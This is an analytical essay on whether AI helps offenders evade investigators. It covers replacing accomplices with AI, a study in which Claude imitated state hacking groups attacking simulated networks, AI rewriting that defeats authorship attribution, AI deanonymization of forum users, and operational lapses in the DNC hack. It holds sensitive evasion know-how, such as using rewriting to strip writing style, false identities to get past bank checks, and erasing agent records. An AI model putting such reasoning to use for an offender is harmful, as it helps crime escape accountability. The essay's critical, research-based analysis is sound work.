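An offender might benefit from replacing only some partners. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has five partners and each has a 10% chance of giving the police useful information. The chance that at least one does is about 41%. With two partners, it falls to 19%.

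Partners differ in how dangerous and how replaceable they are, which that calculation ignores. AI can write code, translate, and negotiate with victims, but it can't collect cash in person or receive money in its own bank account. The people who do those jobs are often within reach of the police, whereas remote specialists may know the offender only by a nickname. Suppose instead that three remote partners each have a 3% chance of giving useful information and two money mules each have a 20% chance. Replacing the three remote partners with AI cuts the chance that at least one person gives useful information only from about 42% to 36%.

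False identities could change this, because an account in an invented name needs no mule. AI that did the specialists' work and also got past banks' identity checks would remove much more of the risk than either kind of help alone.

An offender who uses an AI agent instead of a human accomplice won't have that accomplice making a deal with prosecutors. But the agent may leave records with the company that hosts it or files on the offender's server, while a human accomplice might have kept the same plans in his head. Erasing the agent's memory removes only the copies the offender controls.

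### Technique profiles and shared tools

Analysts recognise hacking groups partly by their technique profiles, the sets of tools and methods each group tends to use. This works only if groups have lasting habits. Mouchoux and Moerman (2024), in *To Change Or To Stick*, looked for such habits in 17,153 articles about cyber threats from 2007 to 2020. They searched the articles about a given group for pairs of techniques where an article that mentioned one usually mentioned the other.

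They found 6,353 of these patterns across 73 groups. The two techniques appeared together at least as often as chance would predict in only 901 patterns, covering 16 groups. For the five groups with the most patterns, 445 of 590 were unique to one group. The patterns that groups shared mainly involved stealth and exploring a victim's network, so hiding techniques may be a poor way to identify a group.

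Mouchoux and Moerman conclude that advanced attackers have signatures. But the articles' writers had already decided which group was responsible. They may have relied on the group's known techniques, which would make each group's behaviour look more consistent than it was.

If many attackers use the same AI, these signatures could become less useful. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. (APTs, or "advanced persistent threats", are skilled, usually state-backed hackers.) They gave the model a description of each group that drew on the group's entry in MITRE's catalogue. They then had it attack two simulated networks, each with an AI defender that had a 30-minute head start. They tested each group on both networks against two defender models, for a total of 20 experiments.

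All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, taking over between two and 12 machines each, while all ten on a better-segmented military network failed or ended in stalemate. In the successful attacks, the share of the model's techniques that appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group it was imitating ranged from 55% for Lazarus, a North Korean group, to 80% for APT29, a Russian one. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the attacks could plausibly be mistaken for the real groups' work, and that individuals could now pass for state hackers.

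The experiments provide no evidence that the imitation misled anyone. Many groups use the same common techniques, so an attack that matches 80% of one group's entry might match nearly as much of another's. The main results don't compare the attacks with other groups' entries, which would show whether the imitation pointed to the intended group. They also don't include any case of an analyst examining an attack and naming the wrong group.

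Balassone and colleagues also say the model imitates groups well enough to frame them, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that its attacks are so generic that they "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles." All 20 attacks began by scanning networks and guessing passwords in the same ways, and differences between the groups appeared only later. Analysts would blame the wrong group if the framing worked, but generic attacks would leave them unsure whom to blame.

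The attacks also lacked some things an analyst would expect from real groups, including custom malware, phishing emails to gain entry, and anti-forensics. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the model took over the defenders' own management software, a tactic that came from none of the five profiles. Analysts who saw this repeatedly might learn to recognise the AI system, though not its user. The tactic may be specific to this model and these networks. A preliminary trial with different agent software and another network reproduced distinctive behaviour for only two of the five groups.

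Many of the study's researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and one of the two defender models. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the simulated networks. The paper declares no competing interests despite these commercial ties. It does report that Alias Robotics' defender did worse than Claude, losing an average of 9.8 machines per attack on the simulated company network, compared with 4.6 for Claude.

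Even a perfect imitation would mislead investigators about only part of what they need to know. Recognising a group helps a government decide whom to sanction, but a criminal court must decide whether a particular person took part, and it cannot establish that from a technique that dozens of people in the group use.

The 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) shows how the two kinds of evidence differ. According to SecurityWeek's *The DNC Hacker Indictment*, the intruders used malware that analysts associated with Fancy Bear, a group long linked to the Russian government. The article calls attribution by tools "somewhat weak", since other hackers could adopt the same ones. Other records tied the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, because the hackers had connected directly from the GRU to a server that controlled the malware and had used the same pool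 of bitcoin to pay for supposedly unrelated identities. Using AI to disguise the malware would not have changed those records.

A false match could still do serious harm if it led one government to retaliate against another. But the technique profile matters little for most fraudsters and novice hackers, because analysts have never compiled one for them.

### Writing style as disguise and clue

People have habits of word choice, phrasing and punctuation that can identify them. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His manifesto and his other writings shared a distinctive combination of 12 individually ordinary words and phrases, such as "at any rate" and "presumably".

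AI rewriting can remove much of this evidence even when the writer isn't trying to hide. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) took blog posts, emails and news articles written before chatbots were common and had a small language model rewrite them to be clearer and more professional. They then tested whether software that had learned each author's style from other texts could still pick the right author. The table shows the results for a program designed to recognise authors.

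| Type of writing | Authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71% | 70% |

The journalists remained easy to identify because each covered a particular subject. For 20 of the bloggers, the program identified the author every time when it combined eight original messages, but only about half the time when it combined rewritten ones. The program had studied only the authors' original writing, so an investigator with rewritten samples to compare might do better.

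Other experiments show that AI can identify anonymous writers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text, without web access or a list of suspects, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, though the reviewers' identities had never been public. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. When it reported at least 25% confidence in an answer, it was right 87% of the time.

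The model's success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in its training data. It correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with no recent activity there. Among the conference reviewers, it named 76% of those it rated most familiar and none of those it rated unknown. A fraudster who has published almost nothing under any name is unlikely to be identified this way. A username is also only a lead, which police would have to follow up with the company that runs the site.

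Investigators often have a list of suspects, which makes the task easier. On 2,000 of the reviews, a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised accuracy from 55% to 76%. Such a list might help when a company suspects one of its employees but doesn't know which.

Desai and colleagues also tested rewriting as a defence, and it protected writers less than in the study of blogs and emails. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 16.8% of original Reddit comments and 10.4% of rewritten ones, a drop of about two fifths, whereas the author-recognition program's accuracy on blogs had fallen by about four fifths. This is probably because the newer models also use a text's subject matter.

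AI can also identify people from the content of their whole accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and other direct identifiers. From these summaries, an AI agent that could search the web correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. About 90% of the names it gave were right. All 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they had not been trying to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

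Another of their experiments was closer to an offender abandoning one account and starting another. They split Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart, then had AI match the parts. When they set it so that 99% of its matches were right, it linked about a third of 5,000 users. These users weren't disguising themselves either, but changing their writing style would not have hidden their jobs, hobbies or home towns.

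An offender might also try to write like someone else. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o, now an old model, imitate individual people's emails, text messages and tweets. The imitations did not fool forensic software, and some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people. Zeng and Nini also describe Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but linguists could tell that she used them differently.

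Newer models may be better at imitating people's writing. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the community. For 45% of the accounts that the model knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the imitated user. But because the same model wrote and judged the comments, this result doesn't show that they would fool forensic software or a linguist.

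Mikros explains that American federal judges assessing evidence consider whether the method behind it is testable, what its error rate is, and whether experts in the field accept it. A chatbot's guess about who wrote a text would have trouble meeting that standard, but police could still use it to decide whose records to request, so these tools could help detectives well before they help prosecutors.

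Whether writing evidence helps offenders or investigators more will therefore depend on the offender's past writing. Someone who has written little in public and has always used AI to rewrite messages may be harder to identify than before, while someone with ten years of posts under an old nickname may be easier to find, and the search now costs a few dollars. The same tools could also help offenders by exposing informants and undercover officers, which tests of writing style don't measure.

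### Lapses over years

Many offenders were caught through mistakes that advice might not have prevented. The DNC hackers worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and presumably already knew anything a chatbot could have told them about hiding. They normally used a service that concealed their location when they logged in as Guccifer 2.0, a supposed Romanian hacker who claimed to have acted alone. At least once they logged in without it and exposed an internet address at the GRU's headquarters.

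A small risk of forgetting adds up over a long operation. Suppose someone logs in 1,000 times and forgets a precaution on average once per 1,000 logins. The chance of at least one lapse is about 63%. If advice halves the error rate, the chance falls only to about 39%. To get it below 5%, the error rate has to fall about twentyfold.

SecurityWeek lists eight kinds of error in the DNC case, and AI could plausibly have helped the hackers avoid three. It could have corrected Guccifer 2.0's poor Romanian, warned the hackers about the Russian-language settings recorded in leaked documents, and made it easier to write new malware instead of reusing a known family. The other errors included reusing accounts, computers and money, and inventing Guccifer 2.0 only after a security company had blamed Russia. Avoiding those would have taken separate resources and earlier planning. SecurityWeek warns that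 "you can never make up for mistakes early in the process", which also applies to someone who consults an AI only after making them.

Some apparent mistakes were compromises. The hackers used servers in the United States, perhaps because American connections would look less suspicious to the victims' security staff than foreign ones. But this also put the servers within reach of FBI warrants. An AI that was good only at avoiding alarms might recommend the same choice and make its user easier to identify.

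Automation could help an offender more than advice, because software can apply the same precautions in every session, while a person may get tired or forget. But it would also repeat any flaw in its set-up, which could give investigators a pattern to follow. And while agents remain as careless as they were in StealthBench, an offender who relies on one to prevent lapses would have to check its work, which takes the same discipline the agent was supposed to replace.
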